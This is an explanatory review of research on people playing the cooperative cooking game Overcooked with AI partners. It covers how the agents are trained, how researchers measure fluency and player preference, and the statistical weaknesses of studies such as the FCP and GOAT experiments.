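# What people think of AI partners in cooperative cooking games: experience, fluency and preference

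## What happens when a person cooks with an AI partner?

*Overcooked* is a cooperative video game from 2016 in which players share a kitchen and race to cook and serve meals. Researchers studying how people and artificial agents work together use a much simpler version, with two cooks, one kind of soup and a single score for the pair. A person at a keyboard controls one cook, and a computer program controls the other. The program has usually learned the game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified game, which became a standard test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers have used it to study unfamiliar partners.

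Most of this research measures the team score, the soups or points a pair earns in a round. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) complained in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that even studies with human players had mostly neglected what those players prefer. A smaller group of studies asks players whether the partner was easy to predict, whether it adapted, helped or got in the way, and which partner they would choose again. Their answers only sometimes agree with the score, and the rules of the game partly explain why.

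### The rules

To make a soup, the players take three onions from a dispenser and put them in a pot, where they cook for 20 time steps. One of them then brings a dish, scoops the soup into it and carries it to the serving counter, which earns the pair a shared reward of 20 points. Dispensers never run out, but a player and a square of counter can each hold only one item at a time.

At every step a player picks one of six actions: moving in one of the four directions, standing still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The standard game has no chat, so a player can signal a plan only by starting to carry it out. Players also cannot walk through each other. If both try to enter the same square, neither moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024). This matters a good deal in a small kitchen.

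Ingredients and round lengths vary between studies. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the onions with tomatoes and ran rounds of 300 steps in one minute, so a soup cooked in four seconds. Carroll and colleagues scored rounds of 400 steps.

### The five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues drew five floor plans, or layouts, and researchers still use them. Each one sets the pair a different problem.

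Cramped Room is a small open room with a single pot. Two cooks can score well there without much planning if they stay out of each other's way.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks stand in separate rooms, with two pots between them that both can reach. In one room, the serving counter is close to the pots and the ingredients are far away, and in the other it's the reverse. Either cook can make soup alone, but the pair does better if one fills the pots and the other serves.

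Coordination Ring is a tight loop, with ingredients, dishes and serving counter in one corner and the pots in the opposite corner. The cooks can both circulate clockwise or both go anticlockwise equally well, but if they go in different directions, they block each other.

Forced Coordination puts the ingredients and dishes on one side of a dividing counter and the pots and serving counter on the other, with one cook on each side. The first cook can only pass things across, and the second can only cook and deliver what arrives. This is the only one of the five layouts that requires cooperation, which is helpful but optional in the other four.

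Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central counter, with the pots, onions, dishes and serving counter on four different sides. One cook can carry everything around the loop alone, but it is faster for one cook to pass onions to the other over the central counter. Newcomers may take a while to notice this.

### Two rounds with the same score

The following two one-minute rounds in Counter Circuit are invented, but they use only moves and failures that researchers have described. Each ends with three soups, or 60 points.

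In the first round, the partner stays beside the onions, putting them on the central counter one at a time. The person stands on the other side, between the counter and the pots, and only has to pick up each onion, turn around and drop it in a pot. After the third onion, the person gets a dish from one end of the kitchen, comes back for the soup and takes it to the serving counter at the other end. By then, more onions are on the central counter. The person is new to the keys and wastes many steps, so the pair makes only three soups, but the person helps make all of them.

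In the second round, the partner always carries its onions clockwise around the loop. The person carries an onion the other way, and they block each other in a corridor one square wide. The person presses the key again, waits, and finally backs up all the way to the onions while the partner keeps walking. Half a minute later, the same thing happens when the person is carrying a dish. The partner is quick enough that three soups still go out, though the person has touched none of them.

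An agent working nearly alone could plausibly make three soups. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person without help could earn roughly 180 points in this kitchen over about 1,200 steps, or a little over two soups per 300 steps. A trained agent wastes fewer steps than a person.

Some players notice when a partner doesn't adapt to them. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that some partners seemed to know to go around, while "others seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Another disliked partners that worked independently and would not accept tomatoes or plates from a slower player. The paper includes only a sample of such comments, so we can't tell how common either complaint was.

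### Why agents that play well with themselves fail with people

The corridor-blocking partner behaves much as self-play agents often do. Self-play is the simplest way to train an agent for this game. The agent repeatedly plays with copies of itself, and training reinforces the actions that led to more soup. This method produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, so it was natural to try it here.

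Carroll and colleagues explained why success in those games need not carry over to cooperation. In a two-player contest, an agent can choose the move with the best guaranteed result, and a mistake by its opponent can only help it. In their small example, the agent picks a branch worth at least 3 points and gets 7 when the human blunders. When the two share a payoff, the agent assumes its partner will also play the best move and picks the branch worth 8. The human plays a different move, and the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

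Self-play agents lack zero-shot coordination, the ability to play well with a partner they never met in training and have not practised with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defined the problem strictly, for agents that train separately and then have to cooperate. That version is easy to test without people, by training several agents with the same method in separate runs and then swapping their partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, did this with ten self-play agents in each of the five kitchens.

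| Layout | Points with its own training partner | Points with a separately trained agent | Points with a separately trained agent, after practice from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The swap barely lowers the score in two kitchens, but in Counter Circuit it cuts the score by almost two thirds, even though both agents learned by the same method and each is good at the game.

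One explanation is that self-play agents learn a single convention. When several ways of playing are equally good, two copies of an agent settle on one, and training never rewards them for learning the others. Carroll and colleagues saw this when their self-play agents played with people. In Coordination Ring, the agents could usually work with only one direction of travel for any given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot while people used both, so an agent would wait at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one.

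The other explanation is that the agent ends up in situations it has never practised. Gessler and colleagues tested this by collecting positions that arose when mismatched agents played together and starting practice rounds from them. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so different agents could not learn a shared convention. The last column of the table gives the result. They concluded that agents fail mostly because their training covers too few of the possible situations, not because coordination is deeply difficult.

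That seems right for Forced Coordination, where the difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to 8. Differences of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so convention may also play a part there. Zhang and colleagues found further signs of convention in self-play agents that had trained in many different kitchens. When placed just below the right-hand pot in Counter Circuit, facing left and holding an onion, some agents tended to keep walking left and others turned to the pot.

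An agent's failures can look absurd to its partner. *PopGen* (2026) reports counts from a variant of the game in which a player has to switch the pot on. When paired with a partner that only loaded ingredients, a self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per round on average and never started the pot. People also stand still for much of a round, as Strouse and colleagues found, and self-play agents rarely encounter that in training.

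People have an advantage over a simulated partner because they learn during the round. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter even when a person stood in it, and people learned to keep it clear. Carroll and colleagues guessed that this adaptation is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated human. If so, part of the score a person earns with a self-play agent comes from the person working around the agent.

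### The partners that players meet

Most later agents are attempts to fix self-play by changing who the agent practises with. One approach starts with behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a program to copy the moves people made in recorded games. The copies are rough. Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 recorded games per kitchen, and they had to add a rule that made a clone move at random after it had been stuck for three steps. A clone can partner a person directly, but it is more useful as a practice partner for another agent. In behavioural cloning play (BCP), an agent learns by reinforcement with a clone as its partner. When Carroll and colleagues paired 60 people with one agent each, the BCP agent earned significantly more points than the self-play agent.

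The alternative is to train without human data and vary the simulated partners. In population play (PP), many agents train together in random pairs, but their shared reward limits variety by pushing the whole group towards the same way of playing. Fictitious co-play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced, avoids this by training 32 self-play agents separately. It keeps three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training, and then trains a new agent with all of them. These partners follow different conventions because they were trained separately, and some are clumsy because their training was unfinished.

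Later methods mostly change how that pool of partners is built. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which gives the agents in the pool extra reward for varied behaviour, then trains the final agent with them. Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), from Li and colleagues, keeps adding new agents to its pool and at each stage trains most with the members that have proved hardest to cooperate with.

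Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed hidden-utility self-play (HSP) for people who may not be playing for points alone. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of a kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup, where onion soup is quicker to make. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to cook onions, so when a person preferred tomatoes, the trained FCP agent put onions in the person's pot and produced a worthless mixture. HSP therefore fills its pool with partners that have private goals, such as a preference for one ingredient, and trains the final agent to score well with them.

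Like all the other agents except the plain clone, the final HSP agent still trains on the game's points. Designers sometimes add a small reward for steps along the way, such as putting an onion in the pot. Delays for a person, such as backing out of a corridor or holding an unneeded dish for a minute, affect the agent's training only if they reduce the number of soups delivered and the practice partners happen to behave like that person. Carroll and colleagues measured points in their study with people, while Strouse and colleagues also asked players which partner they preferred. What do people experience when they play with these agents, and does that experience improve when the score does?

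## How do researchers measure what players think of a partner?

Researchers mostly ask players what they think. In a typical study, a person learns the controls, plays a few rounds with different agents and answers questions along the way. Researchers who build adaptive agents use the answers to find out whether people notice the adaptation, as in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) and *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026).

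In many of these studies, the same person plays with every agent being compared (a within-participant design). Some people rarely give a rating above 4, and others rarely give one below 6. When the same person rates two agents, that habit affects both ratings and cancels out when the ratings are compared. Carroll and colleagues gave each person only one agent, so differences between people remained in their comparison.

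Researchers can also mix the two designs. In the study reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which introduced an adaptive agent called TALENTS, every participant played with all three agents but in only one of three layouts. Comparisons between agents therefore use ratings from the same people, while comparisons between layouts use ratings from different groups.

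### Choosing a partner

The simplest method is a forced choice, in which the player plays a round with each of two agents and then says which they preferred. Both partners are fresh in memory, and the player doesn't have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means. If players choose agent A over agent B in 30 of 40 comparisons, A wins 75% of them. But a player who found A slightly less annoying counts the same as one who loved it, and A could win even if everyone disliked both agents.

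Researchers can instead ask players to rank all the partners at the end. This is efficient, since a ranking of five partners contains ten pairwise comparisons. But it is harder for players, who by then may have forgotten the first partner or confused two that looked alike. A ranking also doesn't show how much more a player liked one partner than another. A player who liked two partners equally and hated the third still has to put the first two in some order.

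A third option is to let players choose a partner for another round, as one experiment on controllable partners did. Players then have to play that round with the partner they chose. This method comes closest to what people would do outside a study, but a player who earns money for each soup may pick the partner that earns the most, regardless of what it was like to play with.

None of these choices comes with a reason, so researchers usually add ratings.

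### Rating a partner

A Likert item is a statement that the player rates on a fixed scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A single item is quick to answer and can target one quality, but the answer depends heavily on the wording. One item in the TALENTS study reads "My teammate's actions were reliable and predictable." An agent that always walks clockwise and blocks the corridor is predictable but unreliable, so a player paired with it has no good way to rate that statement.

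Researchers average several items into a scale so that the result depends less on the wording of any one item. The TALENTS questionnaire has separate scales for fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. Its trust scale includes "My teammate was committed to the task" and "I felt confident in my teammate's abilities." Its coordination scale includes "My teammate contributed equally to the team's performance" and the complaint "I had to carry the weight to make the team better." Researchers have to reverse the answers to such complaints before averaging.

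Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the items rise and fall together. A high alpha means that the items measure something in common, though not necessarily the quality the scale is named after. For example, alpha would also be high if players agreed with every favorable statement about the partner after a good round and with none after a bad one.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s and covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. The TALENTS study dropped only physical demand, which makes sense for a keyboard game. Workload scores don't measure what a person thinks of the partner. A person may work hard because the partner is useless or because it is so fast that the person struggles to keep up. If the agent cooks every soup alone, the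 person may have very little work and still think poorly of the agent.

### Where the fluency scale comes from

Two people who often cook together don't have to stop and work out who will fetch the dish. Guy Hoffman, who studies collaboration between people and robots, calls this fluency and defines it as a "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team" (quoted in Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019, *MAD-TN*).

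*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) studied fluency in a simulated factory. A person carried parts to a workbench, and a simulated robot fetched the tools to join them into carts. For half of the 32 participants, the robot only reacted to what was on the bench. For the rest, it learned the person's habits and began fetching tools in advance. After ten carts, participants rated the statement "The robot contributed to the fluency of the interaction" on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.7 for the anticipating robot and 4.1 for the reacting one.

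The average time to build a cart did not differ significantly between the groups, though people's best times did. Felt fluency had improved more clearly than average speed, so Hoffman and Breazeal looked through the game records for an explanation. Both partners were moving 32% of the time with the anticipating robot, compared with 23% with the reacting one. The anticipating robot's delays after the person put down a part totaled about 10 seconds per cart, compared with about 15 for the reacting robot. People spent about the same time waiting in both groups. Hoffman and Breazeal chose these three measures after the experiment and presented them as hypotheses for others to test.

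By 2019, Hoffman had a questionnaire of eight statements, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024). Two mention fluency: "the human-robot team worked fluently together" and "the robot contributed to the fluency of the collaboration". The other six concern the robot's intelligence, trustworthiness, cooperativeness, commitment and contribution, and whether the human was the most important member of the team.

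Expert reviewers for the database gave the scale six of 13 points on their quality checklist. They found reports of reliability and validity but no factor analysis, which would test whether the eight items reflect one quality or several. They also judged that the items don't capture fluency as Hoffman defined it. That seems fair, since his definition is about timing and a person could trust a robot with poor timing.

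Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* that the item about the most important member was the weakest of the eight in Hoffman's data, and that Hoffman thought later studies could drop it. The TALENTS questionnaire includes a similar item, "I was the most important member of the team", under coordination.

### Computing fluency from a game record

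Researchers can measure observed fluency without a questionnaire, using Hoffman's four measures: human idle time, agent idle time, concurrent activity and functional delay. The first two are the time each partner spends doing nothing, and concurrent activity is the time both spend working at once. Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's action that depends on it. Researchers often divide all four by the length of the task, as in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023).

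The following minute of play in Forced Coordination is invented. The person is on the side with the onions and dishes, and a soup takes four seconds to cook.

| Seconds | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | puts three onions on the dividing counter | stands still |
| 15–20 | stands still | stands still |
| 20–24 | stands still | moves onions to the pot |
| 24–29 | fetches a dish | moves onions to the pot |
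| 29–31 | carries the dish | stands still |
| 31–33 | puts the dish on the dividing counter | walks to the dividing counter |
| 33–38 | stands still | takes the dish and scoops the soup |
| 38–43 | fetches more onions | serves the soup |
| 43–54 | puts three more onions on the dividing counter | stands still |
| 54–57 | stands still | stands still |
| 57–60 | stands still | starts moving the new onions |

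Three handoffs count towards functional delay. The agent starts on the first onions 5 seconds after the person finishes with them, and on the second batch 3 seconds after. It sets off for the dish 2 seconds before the person puts it down, which counts as −2. Isaacson and colleagues explain that a negative delay means one partner anticipated the other.

| Measure | Formula | This minute |
|---|---|---|
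| Human idle time | seconds the person is idle ÷ total seconds | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |
| Agent idle time | seconds the agent is idle ÷ total seconds | 36 ÷ 60 = 60% |
| Concurrent activity | seconds both are active ÷ total seconds | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Functional delay | sum of (start of dependent action − end of earlier action) ÷ total seconds | (5 − 2 + 3) ÷ 60 = 10% |

Now suppose the agent paces whenever it would otherwise stand still. Its idle time falls from 60% to zero, and concurrent activity rises from 20% to 67% because the agent now moves for all 40 seconds that the person is working. The soup still goes out at the same time. By these two measures the pair has become much more fluent, though the person may notice only that the agent keeps moving.

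Researchers have to decide which movements count as work. This is harder when one cook blocks a corridor. A person who keeps pressing a key while the partner is in the way counts as busy if researchers use the key log, but idle if they use the person's position. Functional delay doesn't capture the collision if neither cook was handing anything to the other. Isaacson and colleagues proposed another measure, resource delay, which is the time between when a partner is ready to use something and when it becomes available. It could be adapted to cover a blocked corridor.

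A collaboration can also feel fluent to a player when the recorded measures look poor. A beginner may be grateful for a few seconds of standing still because they can look around the kitchen. According to Weiss and colleagues, Hoffman similarly suggested that people might see the human's chance to rest as a good side of the collaboration.

Attempts to link measured fluency to perceived fluency have had mixed results. Hoffman showed online viewers a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task. Functional delay correlated most strongly with how fluent the viewers thought the team was, while robot idle time and concurrent activity did not correlate significantly. Weiss and colleagues then filmed a person working with a real robot, varied the timing and showed each set of videos to about 50 people. Timing made no clear difference to the ratings of most of the eight statements. The clearest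 exception was "The human-robot team worked fluently together", which viewers rated higher when both partners were active 49% of the time than when both were active 28% of the time.

These participants were viewers, and a person who has to wait for a robot may judge it more harshly than someone who only watches another person wait. So for cooking games, it's safest to use the four measures to describe the round, not to replace asking the player.

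### What can distort the answers

The score on the screen is probably the biggest problem. Suppose a pair delivers six soups and the player then rates how predictable, trustworthy and cooperative the partner was. A player who paid little attention to these qualities may still rate the partner highly on all three because the round went well. This is the halo effect, in which a good overall result tends to raise every separate rating. It could lead players to rate a fast agent as predictable even if it wasn't. Researchers can hide the score until the player has answered, but players can still tell how well the round went by counting soups.

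Some items make this worse because they are about the result. The TALENTS satisfaction scale includes "I felt satisfied with the overall team performance", which a player could strongly agree with while disliking the partner. A visible score can also change how people play. Hoffman and Breazeal displayed the best time so far to motivate participants, but came to regret it. The record was so good that participants kept doubting and changing their strategy, which made it harder for the robot to learn their habits.

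Paying players for performance strengthens the connection between their scores and their opinions of a partner. Participants in the TALENTS study received $7 for about half an hour and up to $3 more depending on their performance, so up to 30% of their pay was at stake. When researchers pay per dish, a slow partner costs the player money, which is a reason to dislike it regardless of how it behaves in a corridor. But players with nothing at stake may not try very hard, and then neither their scores nor their opinions mean much.

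Players also see little of their partner's behavior in rounds of about a minute. If the two block each other for ten seconds, a sixth of the round is gone, and the player may never find out how the agent responds to a change of plan. The TALENTS study used four-minute rounds, partly to give agents time to adapt. Even ten carts may have been too few in the factory, where many people spent the first few trying out different ways of working.

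People get better at the game with practice, whoever their partner is. If practice adds one soup per round, an agent that always comes third has a two-soup advantage over the one that comes first. Players can also carry over habits, such as walking clockwise, that suit one agent and not the next. Researchers therefore randomise or rotate the order of the agents. This balances the advantage across many players, but in a small study one agent can still get more of the late rounds by chance.

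Repeated answers from one person cause a different problem, because they aren't independent. If 20 players each choose between agents A and B ten times, there are 200 choices, but a player who strongly dislikes A will probably choose B all ten times. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 choices carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. An analysis that treats all 200 as independent will find "significant" differences far too often.

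Researchers can avoid treating one player's repeated answers as independent by averaging them first or by using a statistical model that tracks who gave each answer. Larger teams complicate the analysis further. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) teamed two people with one AI, so any opinions the two had of it would come from the same rounds.

Long questionnaires also produce false findings because each extra test adds another chance of error. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 20 independent items on two agents that players like equally has a 64% chance of at least one significant difference. Combining the items into five scales lowers that to 23%. A stricter threshold for each test, such as 5% divided by the number of tests, brings the overall risk back to about 5%. Answers to similar items tend to be correlated, so the uncorrected risk is somewhat lower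 than 64%, but still high enough that one significant item out of 20 is weak evidence.

Researchers often train only one copy of an agent with each method and have every player play with that copy, even in studies with hundreds of players. But copies trained by the same method can have different habits, as self-play agents did in Counter Circuit. If the copy in a study happens to go round the loop the way most people do, players will like it, and researchers will credit the method. Only training several copies with each method helps, because additional players would still be judging the same copy.

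The players are rarely a representative sample of any population. Hoffman and Breazeal recruited from the MIT community. The TALENTS study recruited paid participants through the online platforms Prolific and Cloud Research, where some people click through without reading. The researchers removed answers from people who failed trap questions, which is sensible but can shrink a sample considerably. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, the ratings came from little more than half of the 119 participants. If impatient people fail trap questions more often, the remaining ratings come disproportionately from patient people, who may also rate a slow partner more favorably.

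### Separating the partner from the result

Even with a well-run questionnaire, the agent players like better is often also the one that scored higher. To find out whether players liked the partner or only the high score, researchers can use a regression that holds the score constant. Here are six invented rounds, each with a rating from 1 to 7 for how much the player liked the partner.

| Agent | Soups | Rating |
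|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 |

Players seem to prefer A, which gets an average rating of 5 to B's 4, but the rounds with A also produced four soups on average and the rounds with B only two. At three soups, the only score that occurred with both, B has the higher rating.

A regression makes the same comparison using all the rounds. It fits the equation

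rating = *a* + *b* × soups + *c* × *B*

where *B* is 1 for a round with agent B and 0 for a round with agent A. For these numbers, *a*, *b* and *c* are all exactly 1. Each soup adds one point to the rating, whoever the partner is, and B gets one point more than A at the same score. A's lead of one point therefore consists of two points for its extra soups, minus one point for being A. If B's ratings had been 2, 3 and 4, *c* would have been zero, and the whole difference between the agents would have come from the score.

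Real ratings scatter around the line, so researchers need many more rounds and must again allow for repeated answers. They also need rounds in which the two agents score about equally. If A had always made at least four soups and B at most two, the equation would still give a value for *c*, but only by assuming that the line continues through unobserved scores.

Players who get the same score with different partners may also differ from each other. Three soups was B's best round and A's worst, so perhaps the person who made three soups with B was unusually skilled and enjoyed the game more for that reason. Comparing rounds by the same person reduces this problem, which is another advantage of a within-participant design.

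A positive *c* also doesn't mean players should or would choose B. If B caused the pair to make two fewer soups, a player who picks B for the next round will probably make fewer soups again, so someone who mainly wants a high score may reasonably pick A.

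## Do players prefer the partner they score highest with?

On average, players mostly prefer the partner they score highest with. When Strouse and colleagues tested fictitious co-play (FCP) with people in 2021, they counted soups and asked players which partners they preferred, and FCP came first on both measures. But players also preferred one of the other agents to another that earned them almost exactly as many soups, so score can't fully explain the average preferences.

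### The FCP study

The 114 participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific. After a tutorial and a practice round alone, each played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each of the five kitchens. Their partners were FCP, behavioural cloning play (BCP), population play (PP), a self-play agent and a reduced version of FCP that had practised only with fully trained partners. After every second round, players rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

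Players earned $4 plus 10 cents for each soup they and their partner served. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 soups per round and more than 60% of a player's total pay. This gave players a reason to prefer the partner that served more soups, even if they found all the partners equally pleasant.

FCP delivered significantly more soups with people than any of the other four agents did, and it did at least as well as them in each kitchen. Players also preferred it to all four. The table gives the *t* value for each comparison, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. A larger *t* means stronger evidence of a difference, not necessarily a larger difference.

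| Comparison | *t* for soups | *t* for preference | *p* for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP over self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
| FCP over PP | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| FCP over BCP | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.047 |
| FCP over reduced FCP | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| BCP over PP | about 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.003 |

Strouse and colleagues report only that BCP and PP did not differ significantly in soups. The 0.4 difference between them comes from subtracting their two *t* values against FCP, 7.8 from 8.2. The same method gives 4.5 for BCP over self-play, which matches the published figure.

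The paper's abstract describes a "strong subjective preference" for FCP over all the baselines. That seems fair for self-play but too strong for BCP, where the *p* value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Strouse and colleagues adjusted the score comparisons for multiple testing but report no adjustment for the preferences. Dividing the threshold by the four comparisons with FCP lowers it to 0.0125, and the preference over BCP is then no longer significant. It remains significant under Holm's method, which is less strict with the largest *p* value. Either way, this one study doesn't give us much confidence that people prefer FCP to BCP.

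Part of the difference between the two *t* columns comes from sample size. If the five agents appeared equally often, each played about 456 rounds, but players made only about 114 choices between any two of them. With a quarter as many observations, the standard error doubles and *t* halves. So if players had simply reported the difference in soups, the *t* for preferring FCP over BCP would have been about 3.9, but it was 2.0. The other three preferences for FCP also fall short of half the *t* for soups. People's answers are noisier than a count of soups, which could explain the shortfall, but players may also have cared about something besides soups.

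### Equal scores, different preferences

Players preferred BCP to PP (*p* = 0.003), even though the two agents earned almost the same number of soups with people. The evidence for this preference is at least as clear as the evidence that players preferred FCP to PP, although FCP easily beat PP on soups.

BCP learned with a program that copied human moves, while PP learned only with other agents in training. BCP may have played in a more human way as a result, and players may have liked this, but Strouse and colleagues didn't ask players why they preferred a partner, and the agents differ in other ways too.

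It's also possible that players were following the score. Suppose four players each make three soups with BCP. With PP, three of them make two soups and the fourth makes six. Both agents average three soups, but three of the four players score higher with BCP. If everyone chose the partner they scored higher with, BCP would get 75% of the choices. An agent that is consistently decent can therefore be more popular than one that is usually poor and occasionally excellent, even among players who care only about soups. To rule this out, we would need to compare how many soups each player made in the two rounds they were choosing between.

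Preference didn't closely match score for the reduced FCP agent either. Judging by the *t* values, it trailed FCP in soups at least as clearly as the self-play agent did, but players' preference for FCP over it was less clear than their preference for FCP over the self-play agent. The two score comparisons come from separate statistical models, so this is only a hint that players found the self-play agent worse to play with than you would expect from its score alone.

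### Where preferences departed from the pattern

In two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, players sometimes preferred other agents to FCP, even though none significantly outperformed it overall. These are the two kitchens where the cooks stand in separate areas and can't block each other. If players liked FCP mainly because it stayed out of their way, it would lose that advantage there.

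Chance could also explain this. The study had roughly 23 choices between each pair of agents in each kitchen. Even if two agents were equally popular, one of them would win at least 15 of 23 choices about a fifth of the time. With ten pairs of agents and five kitchens, we should expect a few reversals by chance.

At the end of the study, players could also write about their partners. In the published sample, one player complained that some partners "were chaotic and I could not find a way to adapt to them". Another described partners that took one job, such as filling the pot, and left the player to plate and deliver the soup, which the player thought was the most efficient way to work. A third wrote that finding a good joint strategy took a while with some partners and was "almost instant" with others.

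Strouse and colleagues say that many answers concerned adaptability, specialisation and whether the partner shared the player's goal. These comments are mostly about working together, not the final score. However, players had just been paid for every soup, so they didn't need to explain why they wanted more of them. The published comments also don't identify which agents they describe, so we can't use them to explain why BCP was more popular than PP. Some players may also have just enjoyed the game. One had "never laughed so much in my life" and called all the partners fun.

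### Did players like FCP because it got out of the way?

Strouse and colleagues searched the game records for behavior that might explain both the scores and the preferences. They began with movement, since an agent that moves more may collide less. FCP moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other agent, and it moved the most in every kitchen except Forced Coordination.

People rarely moved, and only BCP and FCP had normally trained with partners like that. BCP trained with a copy of human play, and FCP's partners included untrained agents. This could help explain why players preferred BCP to PP, but it doesn't explain why BCP and PP scored about the same.

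The measure doesn't directly count collisions or how often an agent made way. Pacing inflates both this measure and concurrent activity, while an agent that waits at the entrance to a corridor to let its partner through moves very little. Movement could also be a result of good teamwork, because a team that makes soup quickly has more ingredients to fetch and more dishes to carry.

The researchers then measured how unevenly each player used the pots in two-pot kitchens, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used). People scored 0.14 and FCP scored 0.11, meaning FCP used one pot 55.5% of the time and the other 44.5%. All the other agents strongly favored one pot. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had the same habit, which left them waiting at one pot while people filled the other.

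This is a plausible reason for FCP's higher score, but it doesn't explain much about BCP and PP, since both belonged to the group that favored one pot. It also isn't obvious that people want both pots used equally. Some players liked partners that kept to one job, and players might similarly be happy with one pot per cook.

Neither pattern is necessarily why players preferred FCP. The researchers looked for explanations after they knew which agent had won. With four or five agents, FCP would come first on an irrelevant measure a fifth to a quarter of the time by chance, and many measures can be taken from game records. The agents also differ in many ways at once. FCP moved more, used both pots and earned more soups, so we can't tell from averages which of these mattered to players.

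Strouse and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory. It provides hypotheses to test on new players. For example, a researcher could modify a copy of an FCP agent to use only one pot, keeping the rest of its behavior as similar as possible. If players then preferred the original, pot use would be a much better-supported explanation for their preference. The later Behavior Shaping experiments came closer to this by deliberately changing agents' behavior.

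Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that an agent trained to score points may be a poor partner if the points don't match how people approach the task. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) later addressed this problem.

### Better agents in harder kitchens

FCP is no longer the strongest partner by score, since an agent called CECP outscored it with people in 2026. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced another newer method, generative online adversarial training (GOAT), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They tested it in two of the harder kitchens and collected scores and ratings.

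GOAT searches for the partners its agent is worst at helping. It starts with a generative model, a program that learns from recorded games and can produce new simulated partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already used such a model in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, samples partners from the model at random. GOAT adds a second program, the adversary, that searches the model for difficult partners while the agent learns to play with them.

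GOAT rewards its adversary for choosing partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 100 points with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent evidently has something to learn. But a partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary for low scores instead, it chose partners like this, and the resulting agent did worse in simulated tests.

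The adversary can select partners from the generative model but can't change the model. This restriction is supposed to stop the adversary from producing partners that deliberately sabotage the game, since the model learned from agents that were trying to cooperate.

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific for the human study. Each person played six rounds in random order, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. The researchers had trained five copies of each agent and picked one at random for each round, so the results depend less on how any single copy plays.

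The rounds took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. In the second, players can make soup from either onions or tomatoes, and they have to agree on a recipe although they cannot talk. In Counter Circuit, GOAT scored significantly higher than FCP, BCP and CoMeDi, an agent whose practice partners were chosen to play badly with one another. Its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA and the agent trained with maximum-entropy population training (MEP). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT outscored the other five agents and scored 38% higher than the previous best method.

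The reported *p* values make this result look more certain than it can be. For GOAT against CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, the paper gives *p* = 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. Even if all 40 people had played both agents in that kitchen, a standard *t*-test would produce a value that small only if the two averages were hundreds of standard deviations apart. Chaudhary and colleagues don't state what they counted as one observation. They may have treated many moments from the same round as independent. GOAT may well be better, but we should rely on the size of its lead rather than the *p* values.

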